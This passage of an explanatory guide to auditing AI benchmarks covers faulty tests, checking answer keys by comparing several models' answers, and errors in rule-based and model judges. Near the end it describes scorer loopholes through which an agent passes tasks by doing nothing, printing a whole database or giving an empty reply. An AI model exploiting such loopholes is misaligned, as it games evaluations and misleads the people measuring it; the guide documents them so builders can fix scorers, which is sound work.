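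*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger audit. Agents combined users' complaints, records of earlier attempts and fresh runs of the reference solutions, then proposed repairs for the benchmark's maintainers to accept or reject. The maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some of the 28 had more than one fault. In 16, the tests did not match the instructions. Twelve had broken after release because an outside resource, such as a software package or website, had changed. Eight had problems with memory, time limits or other parts of the environment.

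Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%. On one, which requires a single file that works as both a C and a Python program, the rate rose from 5% to 80% after only the tests were changed. Repairs can also lower scores. On a task about fixing the layout of a document, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%, because the old tests had no correct result to compare with and accepted wrong ones. The scores of 19 agents changed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking.

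The auditing agents flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which were on the final list of 28, giving a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. The recall probably overstates their ability, because the agents had helped to draw up the list. Buchanan and colleagues also tried the agents on 34 random tasks from another collection, all of which people reviewed. The agents flagged 14, of which 12 were faulty. They missed a wrong reference answer, a scorer whose verdict varied between runs, and a question with two plausible answers. Even a thorough audit can miss faults. For example, `regex-log` is not among the 28 revised tasks.

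The time limit also affects which attempts pass. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one agent program than with another, but most of the gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long. The researchers therefore recommend allowing at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and the tests need. A builder should publish the limits with the scores.

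### How often tests accept wrong programs

A builder can measure a set of tests directly by running it on many programs already known to be right or wrong. *CodeContests+* (2025) did this with 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each competition problem. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared four collections of generated tests in a similar way. The table gives its results for 1,000 problems on which the scorer only compares outputs.

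| Tests | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| TACO | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| CodeContests+ with targeted tests added | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Even the best of the four original collections accepted about one wrong program in seven. An agent wrote the targeted tests in the last row by studying programs that were known to be wrong but had passed, and searching for inputs that would make them fail. A trusted solution, not the agent, supplied the expected outputs. The improvement is large but may be smaller for new programs, because the agent aimed its tests at wrong programs from the same collection.

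Lenient tests help weak models most. If a model truly solves a share *a* of the problems, its expected score with the CodeContests+ tests is

0.96*a* + 0.143(1 − *a*).

A model that solves 90% of the problems would score about 88%, and one that solves 20% would score about 31%, so the gap between them would shrink from 70 points to 57. These estimates assume that models' wrong programs are as easy to catch as the submissions in the experiment.

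Tests from real projects can also accept incorrect code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found incorrect solutions that had passed all the developers' tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They had a model write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to reject them. Thirty leading systems had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.78%). The top system fell from first place to fifth, as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

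One task is to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the original fix converts the password to text first. The old tests used only text passwords, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed. The new tests also use a numeric password. One could object that this is too strict because the task never mentions numeric passwords.

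Yu and colleagues found this problem on a larger scale. They read the new tests for all 500 tasks and had to correct 53 sets by hand because those tests required details of the original fix. Without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests would have rejected 15% of the fixes instead of 20%. After adding generated tests to catch wrong programs, a builder therefore has to run different correct programs against the tests again.

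The experiment also shows that broken solutions need to be plausible. Zhang and colleagues made theirs for SWE-bench Verified by deleting one line from the correct fix. The official tests caught the deletion on every task with stable results, so this check alone would have made the tests look almost perfect.

Generated tests can also reject many correct solutions when the model that writes them has no reference solution. Zhang and colleagues built a system that writes tests without one. With their main model, the system's tests for Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A builder who has a reference solution can catch this failure by first checking that the tests accept it.

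Tests that experts write by hand specifically for a benchmark, as OpenAI recommends, can also have faults. Zhang and colleagues consider DeepSWE's tests, which were written this way, the strongest they examined. Yet on 36 of 106 tasks, a solution missing a whole block of the correct change got full marks. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 task descriptions left a requirement unclear.

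### Repairing a task

When the tests check for a requirement that the description doesn't mention, the builder can change either one. In an earlier repair of Terminal-Bench 2, the company Z.ai added the missing requirement to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating the requirement can give away part of the answer. For `duplicates`, adding "in order of their second appearance" to the task would make the tests fair but would also hint at how the reference solution works.

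If a requirement that the tests enforce is a real part of the job, the task description should state it. For one database task, the old tests failed any agent that changed even one byte of the database file, and the repaired instructions now forbid such changes. These repairs are hard to automate. In the SWE-Gym audit, models tried to add the missing requirements without revealing the solution, and only 184 of 588 attempts passed a new audit.

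## Comparing the answers of several models

Many generated items, such as questions about law, medicine or economics, have answers that no program can compute or test. For these, a builder can have several models answer each item without seeing the answer key, then compare their answers with the key. The check costs little and works in any subject, but it is much less informative if the models all make the same mistakes.

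### Confirming a key and flagging one

Each model should get exactly what a test-taker gets and answer independently. If all the models give the keyed answer, the builder usually keeps the item. If they agree on a different answer, someone reviews the key. If they disagree, the question may be ambiguous or just hard, so someone has to read it. Some builders act only on unanimous answers, and others on a majority. For free-form answers, a judge must first decide which responses mean the same thing.

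A small programming mistake can ruin the comparison. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) describe an early version of their software that copied some of the models' answers from the answer key. After they fixed this, the number of items on which all the models contradicted the key rose elevenfold.

People often confuse using the comparison to confirm answer keys with using it to flag them. A builder confirms a key by accepting an item into the test because the models agree with its key, and flags a key by sending the item to a reviewer because the models agree on a different answer. Confirming requires much stronger evidence because, if the models are wrong, it can let a wrong key into the test, whereas flagging only wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time.

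### Two models that share mistakes

Suppose two models answer 1,000 multiple-choice items with four options each, and each model gets 800 right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 640 items (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 40 (0.2 × 0.2). With three wrong options to choose from, they pick the same one on a third of those 40, or about 13. They therefore agree on about 653 items, and 98% of the answers they agree on are right.

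Now suppose the same items are hard for both models. Both are wrong on 100 items instead of 40, and they choose the same wrong option on 70 of these. Each model still makes 200 errors, so both are right on 700 items. They now agree on 770 items, but only 91% of the agreed answers are right. A builder could easily mistake the higher agreement for a sign of better answers. The problem is worse with yes/no questions, because two models that are both wrong always agree.

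So far the example has no answer key. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 keys are wrong, for reasons unrelated to the models' mistakes. The two models that share mistakes would then sort the items like this:

| Models' answers | Right key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Both match the key | 658 | 1 |
| Both choose the same other option | 66 | 45 |
| The models disagree | 216 | 14 |

The check flagged 111 items, of which 45 had wrong keys (41% precision), and those 45 were among 60 wrong keys in total (75% recall). It looks excellent at confirming keys, since only 1 of the 659 it confirmed was wrong.

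But that depends on the key's errors being independent of the models' errors. They may be independent if a person copied the wrong line from a textbook. The key of a generated item, however, usually comes from another language model, which may have made the same mistake as the models checking it. If both models repeat the generator's wrong answer on 30 of the 60 items, the builder confirms about 690 keys, of which 4.4% are wrong, not much lower than the 6% in the unchecked test.

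### Twelve models against the MMLU key

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes the best evidence that flagging works. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option, but the key listed a different one. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts preferred a third option.

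One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when Americans import an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Even if the key was right in all six unsettled cases, this flag's precision was 91%. Its recall was much lower. Gema and colleagues' expert audit of MMLU had already corrected 85 of the keys, and the twelve models' answers unanimously contradicted only 34 of these (40%). Including the 29 errors that Yue and Vance newly found would raise recall to 63 of 114 (55%), but that would be misleading because they found those 29 using the flag.

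Recall is low partly because one dissenting model is enough to keep a wrong key from being flagged. On a public test like MMLU, a model may dissent because it has memorised the published key. A builder can catch more errors by accepting a majority, but will also get more false alarms. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, gives some idea of the false alarms to expect. It found 107 questions that twelve models all got wrong according to the key. On 94 of them, at least eight models agreed on the same answer.

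Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then judged these keys without seeing the twelve models' answers, and a second reviewer had instructions to defend the key. Both rejected the key in 59 of the 94 cases (63%). Because this audit also relied on models, it may have repeated some of the twelve models' mistakes, so the true precision could be lower than 63%. Across these and other groups, 125 questions had keys that failed the audit. Removing them raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking the same, except that two models were no longer tied.

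When a model's answer disagrees with the answer key, the disagreement doesn't show which part of the item is faulty. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists examined models' answers to questions from six physics tests. They found that most of the audited answers marked wrong involved a wrong reference solution, a grading mistake or an unclear question. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists' corrections. Some of that rise may come from excluding questions rather than correcting keys.

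An item may also be flawed when every model gets it wrong but their answers differ. *Hard or Mislabeled?* examined VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, each answered by ten people. At most three of the ten gave the official answer for 13% of all the questions, compared with 53% of the questions that every model failed. For one question, the official answer was "dissecting worm", which two people had given, while the models' answers included "craft", "looking" and "examining specimen". When answers vary this much, the question is probably too open, and changing the official answer won't fix it.

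### When unanimous answers are wrong

The evidence on confirming is much less encouraging. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, each question from four medical tests eight times, and counted how often all eight answers agreed:

| Test | Questions with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
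| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

These eight answers came from one model, so they share its misconceptions. A panel of different and stronger models would probably do better. A medical model of the same size, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, was wrong in only 6.2% of its unanimous answers on MedQA. Some answers marked wrong may be correct, because the key itself is wrong. But wrong keys can't explain the 79% on MedXpertQA, whose questions are written for experts. Agreement was least reliable on the hardest test, where a builder most needs help with the keys.

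Letting the models discuss their answers is unlikely to help. When the eight answers differed, the system retrieved documents, showed the model its earlier answers and asked again, until all eight agreed or eight rounds had passed. The error rate was 13.4% for questions that ended after the first round and 58.2% for those that ended in the fourth. The questions that took more rounds were probably harder, but the instructions also pushed the model towards agreement. A builder should therefore compare the models' first answers, given before any model has seen another's.

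Different models share mistakes too. Degtiarev and colleagues tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. On 134 questions, every readable answer was the same option and contradicted the key. The researchers treat these questions as candidates for review and did not check by hand how many of the keys were wrong.

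Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found the same pattern in 305 human-written multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed a correct answer given by at least one model on about 14% of the questions.

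The problem also appears in tasks that require judgment. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had three models from different developers label the cause of the student's error in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions. Cohen's kappa was 0.76–0.78 between the models but only 0.52–0.60 between each model and the labels that two researchers had agreed on. The models tended to label too many errors as conceptual misunderstandings.

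The human labels are also open to dispute, since the two researchers' kappa was 0.59 before they discussed their differences. All three models received the same written rules and 17 worked examples, which may have pushed them towards the same answers. Even so, a builder who saw only how well the models agreed would have trusted their labels far too much.

### An easier task with better results

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a simpler task. A model reads a product description and decides whether the text supports a stated property. If the description of a laptop stand mentions a silver finish, the colour "silver" is correct and "black" is incorrect. If the description does not state the weight, "1.2 kg" gets the label "unknown".

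The researchers generated 12,726 such cases with labels and had seven models judge each one with three different prompts. They accepted a label without human review if it matched the majority of the 21 votes, as it did in 11,310 cases. An expert then checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12 (3.0%). None of the 12 was among the 100 labels with a unanimous vote, but a sample that small means the true error rate for unanimous labels could still be about 3%. Unanimous cases made up a larger share of all accepted labels than of the sample, so the estimated error rate for all accepted labels is lower, at 2.4%.

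In the other 1,416 cases, the majority contradicted the label, and an expert found that the label was wrong in 946 of them, so the vote's precision in flagging wrong labels was 66.8%. If 2.4% of the accepted labels are also wrong, about 270 errors went unflagged, and the vote's recall was 78%.

Agreement probably worked better here than on the medical tests for two reasons. The description contains the evidence, so a model relies little on knowledge it could have learned wrongly. Each accepted label was also supported by both the procedure that generated it and the models that voted. Wang and colleagues' figures, by contrast, come from agreement among a model's own answers, with no separately produced label. A builder who wants to confirm keys should get them from a source other than the models, for example by taking the key from a reference work and asking the models to derive it from the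 question.

The 21 votes were worth far fewer than 21 independent opinions. The average correlation between the errors of two votes was 0.36. A common formula converts *n* votes with an average correlation of *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 21 votes, this gives 21/8.2, or about 2.6, which matches Scarinci and colleagues' estimate. A thousand votes with the same correlation would give only 2.8, so adding more judges of the same kind is nearly useless.

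### How dropping disputed items removes hard ones

Deleting every item on which the models contradict the key or each other removes most wrong keys, but also many of the hardest sound items. In the example with two models, a builder who kept only the 659 items on which both models match the key would have a test with almost no wrong keys. But both models would score 100% on it, so it could no longer be used to find what either of them can't do.

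Keeping only the items on which both models match the key would also make the test easier for other models. Suppose 240 of the 940 items with right keys are hard, and the two models match the key on 60 of these and on 598 of the easier ones. Among the items with right keys, the share of hard ones would fall from 26% to 9%. Keeping only the items that models fail makes the test harder but also raises the share of wrong keys, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam.

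*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) measured this loss on 100 cases in which a model's answers to questions about an image seemed to be wrong. An audit had found that 45 were real errors by the model and 37 came from wrong labels. A panel of three judges then answered the questions without seeing the labels. The panel rejected 36 of the 37 cases with wrong labels, but also 15 of the 45 real errors, so it would have discarded a third of the sound questions that had exposed a weakness in the model. Since the researchers used these 100 cases to calibrate the panel, it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

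Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss this trade-off in *RankJudge*. Their benchmark tests how well models judge conversations. Each item is a pair of generated conversations, one with a deliberate flaw, and the judge has to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed automatic checks. The researchers dropped 118 of these because all 21 judges were right or all were wrong, so the pairs couldn't help to rank the judges. They later dropped the hardest 5% of the rest, even though hard pairs are the most useful for separating strong judges.

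They had good reason to suspect the labels of the hardest pairs. In a random sample of 120 pairs, they found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label, mostly among the most difficult. They also found that a small model did less than half as well when trained on the hardest fifth of the pairs as when trained on the easiest 60%. This is weaker evidence of wrong labels, because a small model may learn less from hard examples even when the labels are correct.

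Restoring the hardest 5% of pairs hardly changed the ranking of the judges. The rank correlation was at least 0.997, and the top ten kept their order. Cutting these pairs may matter more as judges improve, because they are the ones on which the best judges would differ. Tang and colleagues recalculate the cut whenever the set of judges changes. This solves part of the problem, but scores from different dates may then rest on different items.

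If possible, a builder should delete a disputed item only after someone has found the fault, because votes alone can't separate broken questions from sound ones. Nearly all 15 models failed each of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian law test. According to Manrique and colleagues, two of these questions depend on a document that the prompt didn't include, one is ambiguous, and another has an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". These four need repair. But in two others the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid in favour of a more specific answer, and one depends on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data.

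If there are too many disputed items to read, the builder can check a random sample of them and report scores with and without the unchecked ones. The difference between the two scores at least shows readers how much the results depend on those items.

### Making the answers more independent

Using models from different developers helps a little. In SynthAVE, three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%. But developers train on much of the same text, and strong models tend to resemble each other. On the Colombian law test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

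Tools can add evidence that doesn't come from a model's memory. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, had small models produce many solutions to each maths problem and learn from the most common answer. That answer was wrong much more often on harder problems, so the researchers had another model turn each solution into a short program and gave the solution extra votes if the program's output matched its answer.

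Suppose six of ten solutions give 12 and four give 15, so an ordinary vote selects 12. If the programs confirm three of the solutions that give 15 and none of the others, and each confirmed solution counts as four votes, then 15 wins by 13 votes to 6. With this kind of weighting, all five models that Liao and colleagues trained did better than with ordinary voting, by up to 5 percentage points on problems from AIME 2024. This is only indirect evidence about answer keys, because the study measured the trained models' accuracy. A program can also correctly compute the answer to a misread question, so it catches calculation errors more reliably than misunderstandings.

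For factual questions, a builder can search for evidence against the agreed answer. Wang and colleagues had their model write search queries that might support the other options, then answer again using the retrieved documents. On three of the medical tests, 14.0–26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. The changes depended on the documents. Telling the model to argue against its answer without them changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA.

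The search is better at flagging possible errors than at confirming correct answers. In a version with neutral instructions, 12 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers on MedQA changed, along with about 23 of the 646 right ones. About a third of the changed answers had been wrong, compared with 13% of all the unanimous answers, but the other 88 wrong answers did not change. Wang and colleagues also compared the explanations behind the eight answers, expecting explanations for a wrong answer to fit together less well. This separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.6.

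The generator shouldn't check its own items, because it can easily miss the same mistake twice, as may have happened with Islam and colleagues' textbook problems. In RankJudge, GPT-5.5 wrote and verified the conversations and ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order.

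Better models may not stop judges from preferring their own output. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known language-model experiments with 20 newer models. The original effect had largely disappeared in 22 cases and had grown stronger in only three, one of which was this preference. A builder should therefore leave the generator out of the panel, even if it is the strongest model available, and flag its score if it later takes the test.

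## Checking the scoring of free-form answers

Even with a correct key, a scorer can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Most scorers for free-form answers use a program to extract the final answer from the response, normalise it by removing differences in spacing and notation, and compare it with the key. Some then pass unmatched answers to a judge.

### From response to mark

Extraction is difficult because models often write pages of working. The program in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) first looks for `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command in which many tests ask models to put their answer. If there is no box, it takes the text after "the answer is", or the last number in the response if that phrase is missing too. If a model answers Nadia's item with "She pays $7.00 for all 24 items", it extracts 24.

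Small details of the extraction rule can change scores a lot. The scorer of ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, recognises "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) changed it to accept both, and the accuracy of Llama 3.2 11B on the same stored responses rose from 44.8% to 74.3%.

A response may also name several options. MMAD, a test about defects in industrial products, comes with thirteen scoring programs. Eleven take the last option letter in a response as the answer, and two take the first. A reasoning model that repeated the options before answering scored 78.4% with the last letter and 68.9% with the first. The last letter was the model's real answer in every case.

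Normalisation should remove differences in spacing and typesetting, but it often misses some. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gives an example in which Math-Verify, a widely used answer checker, rejected 1/4 because the model had typeset the fraction with `\dfrac` and the key used `\frac`. The two commands differ only in the size of the printed fraction. Math-Verify also rejected "C" when the key was "(C)".

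The comparison can be textual, numeric or symbolic. A textual comparison rejects 4.00 when the key is 4, and a numeric one accepts it. For formulas, many scorers use SymPy, an algebra program that can work out that 2(*x* + 1) equals 2*x* + 2. But SymPy first has to read the notation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a case in which SymPy failed to match −4*in* with −4*ni*, when the two answers also typeset the *i* differently.

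Units cause similar trouble, since a scorer without a conversion table rejects "180 minutes" when the key is "3 hours". *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a scorer that converts units first and then accepts an answer *a* if

|*a* − *e*| / |*e*| ≤ 0.05

for at least one accepted value *e*. With a key of 200 milligrams, it accepts anything from 190 to 210. That is reasonable for a measurement, but for a count it would accept 104 instead of 100. Even a much narrower tolerance can be too wide. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker with a relative tolerance of 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the key was 10,000 or more.

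### When a response chooses no option

Hasan and Lwowski describe a model that had to decide whether an industrial part was defective and replied, "The object is a nail." MMAD's scorer picks the option whose spelling is closest to the response, however poor the match. Here it picked "Yes" and marked the response correct.

To measure the effect, Hasan and Lwowski ran five small vision models on MMAD and scored the same responses under different rules:

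| Model | Scorer picks the closest option | Scorer counts unclear responses as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 74.1% | 52.2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Three models that gave clear letters | No difference | No difference |

Changing only the rule for scoring responses without a clear letter moved a score by up to 22 points. People read 110 of these responses and found that the models had committed to an option in only 23% of them, but the closest-option rule marked 72% correct. Counting unclear responses as wrong also makes some errors, because in 17% of these responses the model had given the right answer in words, such as "No."

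Picking the closest option can also lower a score. The scorer of PMC-VQA, a medical test, applies this rule even to responses that clearly give an option letter, which lowered Llama's score by 19 points. In MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, a language model extracts the answer first, which reduced the effect of the closest-option rule from 10 points to 0.9.

Hasan and Lwowski found no reliable change in the models' ranking when they varied only how the scorer treated unclear responses. Larger models tend to follow the requested format, so the effect on them is probably smaller. But the model whose score depended on whether the scorer took the first or last letter had followed the format perfectly. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing scores under at least two rules, along with the share of responses from which the scorer could not extract an answer.

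### Testing a scorer

A builder can test a scorer by giving it responses whose correct marks are already known. The set should include right answers in varied forms, near misses, hedged answers, empty responses and confident wrong answers. Here is a small set for Nadia's item, whose key is 7:

| Response | Correct? | Exact match with "7" | Search for "7" anywhere | Last number equals 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
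| 7 | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| $7.00 | Yes | **Reject** | Accept | Accept |
| She pays $7 for all 24 items | Yes | **Reject** | Accept | **Reject** |
| Seven dollars | Yes | **Reject** | **Reject** | **Reject** |
| $7.50 | No | Reject | **Accept** | Reject |
| Either 12 or 7 | No | Reject | **Accept** | **Accept** |
| It can't be 7 | No | Reject | **Accept** | **Accept** |
| The total is definitely $12 | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |
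| (empty) | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Bold type marks the errors. The exact match makes three false rejections and no false acceptances, the search makes one false rejection and three false acceptances, and the last-number rule makes two of each. The last two scorers would look equally good if only total errors were counted, at four errors each, although the search is far easier to fool.

Some published checks test the scorer only on correct answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* gave its scorer every answer key in six typesetting variations, and the scorer accepted all of them. This check is useful for finding bugs, but a scorer that accepts everything would also pass it. *Scientific Agents* (2026) also tested a rule-based scorer for biology questions on wrong answers. The standard rules rejected only 16 of 32 wrong responses, which included hedges and negated answers. Stricter rules,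 which excluded negations, alternatives and responses of more than 15 words, rejected 31 of the 32 and still accepted 16 of 17 correct responses.

Judges need the same test. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a judge on 473 constructed cases, including 100 empty responses. The judge made three errors, each time by accepting an empty response. A line of code that rejects empty responses before they reach the judge would prevent these errors.

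Constructed cases test only for errors the builder thought of, so the builder should also label a sample of real responses from each model, including some that the scorer accepted. A few dozen responses aren't enough to establish a low error rate.

### How a scorer can reverse a ranking

Suppose a builder tests a scorer on 400 labelled responses, half from model A and half from model B:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
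|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The scorer falsely rejects 10% of right answers and falsely accepts 6% of wrong ones. If these rates apply equally to every model, a model with true accuracy *a* has an expected score of

0.90*a* + 0.06(1 − *a*) = 0.06 + 0.84*a*.

The factor 0.84 is 1 minus the two error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calls it the Youden index. As long as it is above zero, error rates that are the same for both models shrink the gap between their scores but keep their order. Model A, with a true accuracy of 80%, would score 73.2%, and model B, with 76%, would score 69.8%.

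But the rates may differ between models. Suppose model A writes its formulas in unusual forms, so the scorer rejects 15% of its right answers and accepts 2% of its wrong ones. Model B writes neat but sometimes vague answers, for which the rates are 5% and 10%. These rates average out to the same 10% and 6%, but on a test of 1,000 items the result changes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 760 |
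| Right answers accepted | 680 | 722 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 24 |
| Score | 68.4% | 74.6% |

The weaker model now leads by more than six points. The combined table does not show the problem, so builders should calculate error rates separately for each model.

### Two judges on Omni-MATH-2

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, revised Omni-MATH, a human-written set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem twice, and the team edited 647 of them (14.6%). The team tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for a judge that compares a response with an exact answer, including 115 that ask for a proof, 61 that come with an image and 54 that ask for an estimate.

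For 28 of the problems with images, GPT-5 correctly answered that information was missing, but one judge marked all 28 responses wrong and the other marked 27 wrong. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 points under the contest's rules, but the judges gave it no credit because it didn't equal the exact value.

Ballon and colleagues then had two judges score five models on the remaining 4,181 problems. One judge was Omni-Judge, a small model that the original builders had trained for this test, and the other was GPT-5 mini, a general model.

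| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro moved from third place, almost level with GPT-5, to first. The judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and scored Kimi 3.9 points higher.

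To find out which judge was wrong, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 responses on which the judges disagreed. Fourteen of these cases involved a faulty key or question. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it didn't recognise an equivalent answer. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the key was 1/2 + √93/6.

GPT-5's two scores differ by only one point, so about 190 of the 338 disagreements must have favoured it under one judge and about 150 under the other. Most of the errors cancelled out in its total. A builder therefore can't treat two judges as interchangeable just because they give a model similar scores. The audit covered only GPT-5's responses, so it is indirect evidence that Gemini deserved first place. It also can't reveal answers that both judges marked wrongly.

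### Measured errors of rules and judges

When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these checkers on responses to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. On a set of general science questions, one of them accepted just 47%. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems with more complicated answers, so rule-based scoring can understate progress.

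Xin measured false rejections without human labels by rewriting keys in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and counting how many rewrites each checker accepted. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%. Two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. With its default setting, 93% of the failures were caused by spaces and punctuation, which a builder can fix with a few lines of code. These rates don't apply directly to a real test, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. The fourth checker never rejected a rewrite it could read, but it crashed or gave no verdict on 13% of them. A builder should count such failures separately because they need a different fix.

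Judges are more flexible, but they accept more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule falsely accepted no answers and falsely rejected 10.4%, while a judge falsely accepted 33.6% and falsely rejected 16.2%. Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. But one model trained to rate mathematical answers falsely accepted only 2.0%, though it falsely rejected 39.2%.

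Newer and stronger judges seem to do much better on short answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro performed almost identically to human graders. In *Theoria* (2026), two strong judges agreed on 184 of 185 responses, but this is weaker evidence than agreement with humans because models can share mistakes.

Combining the methods is often the best choice. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) uses SymPy first and calls a judge only if SymPy can't confirm the answer. Huang and colleagues found that this arrangement increased the share of correct answers that were recognised by about 3 percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. The judge can't correct the rule when it accepts a wrong answer, because the judge only sees answers the rule didn't accept.

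A second scorer is also a useful check. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), a rule and a trained model scored only 25 of 1,069 mathematics responses differently, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon.

### Credit for doing nothing

When an AI agent carries out a task, the scorer may inspect the result instead of a written answer. Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks using their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions about tasks, scoring and reporting. In seven of the ten, a passing score did not reliably indicate that the agent had succeeded.

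In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, some customers' requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The scorer counts these tasks as solved if the database stays the same. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks solved by an agent based on GPT-4o. On another 2% of the airline tasks, the scorer checks whether certain database text appears anywhere in the response, so an agent can pass by printing the whole database.

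WebArena, a test of how well agents use websites, has a similar fault. When the right response is that a task can't be done, its judge also accepts an empty reply. According to the checklist, builders should check that a scorer handles negations, resists guessing and gives no credit for listing every possible answer. For impossible tasks, the scorer could require the agent to explain why it can't do them.

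### Scoring with a rubric

An essay or explanation has no single correct answer to match, so builders often give the judge a rubric listing what a good response should contain. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models score 996 students' answers to science questions from 0 to 4 on five criteria, such as whether the answer covers the required concepts. Each model scored every answer three times. The scores were very consistent, with reliability between 0.977 and 0.992, where 1 is perfect.

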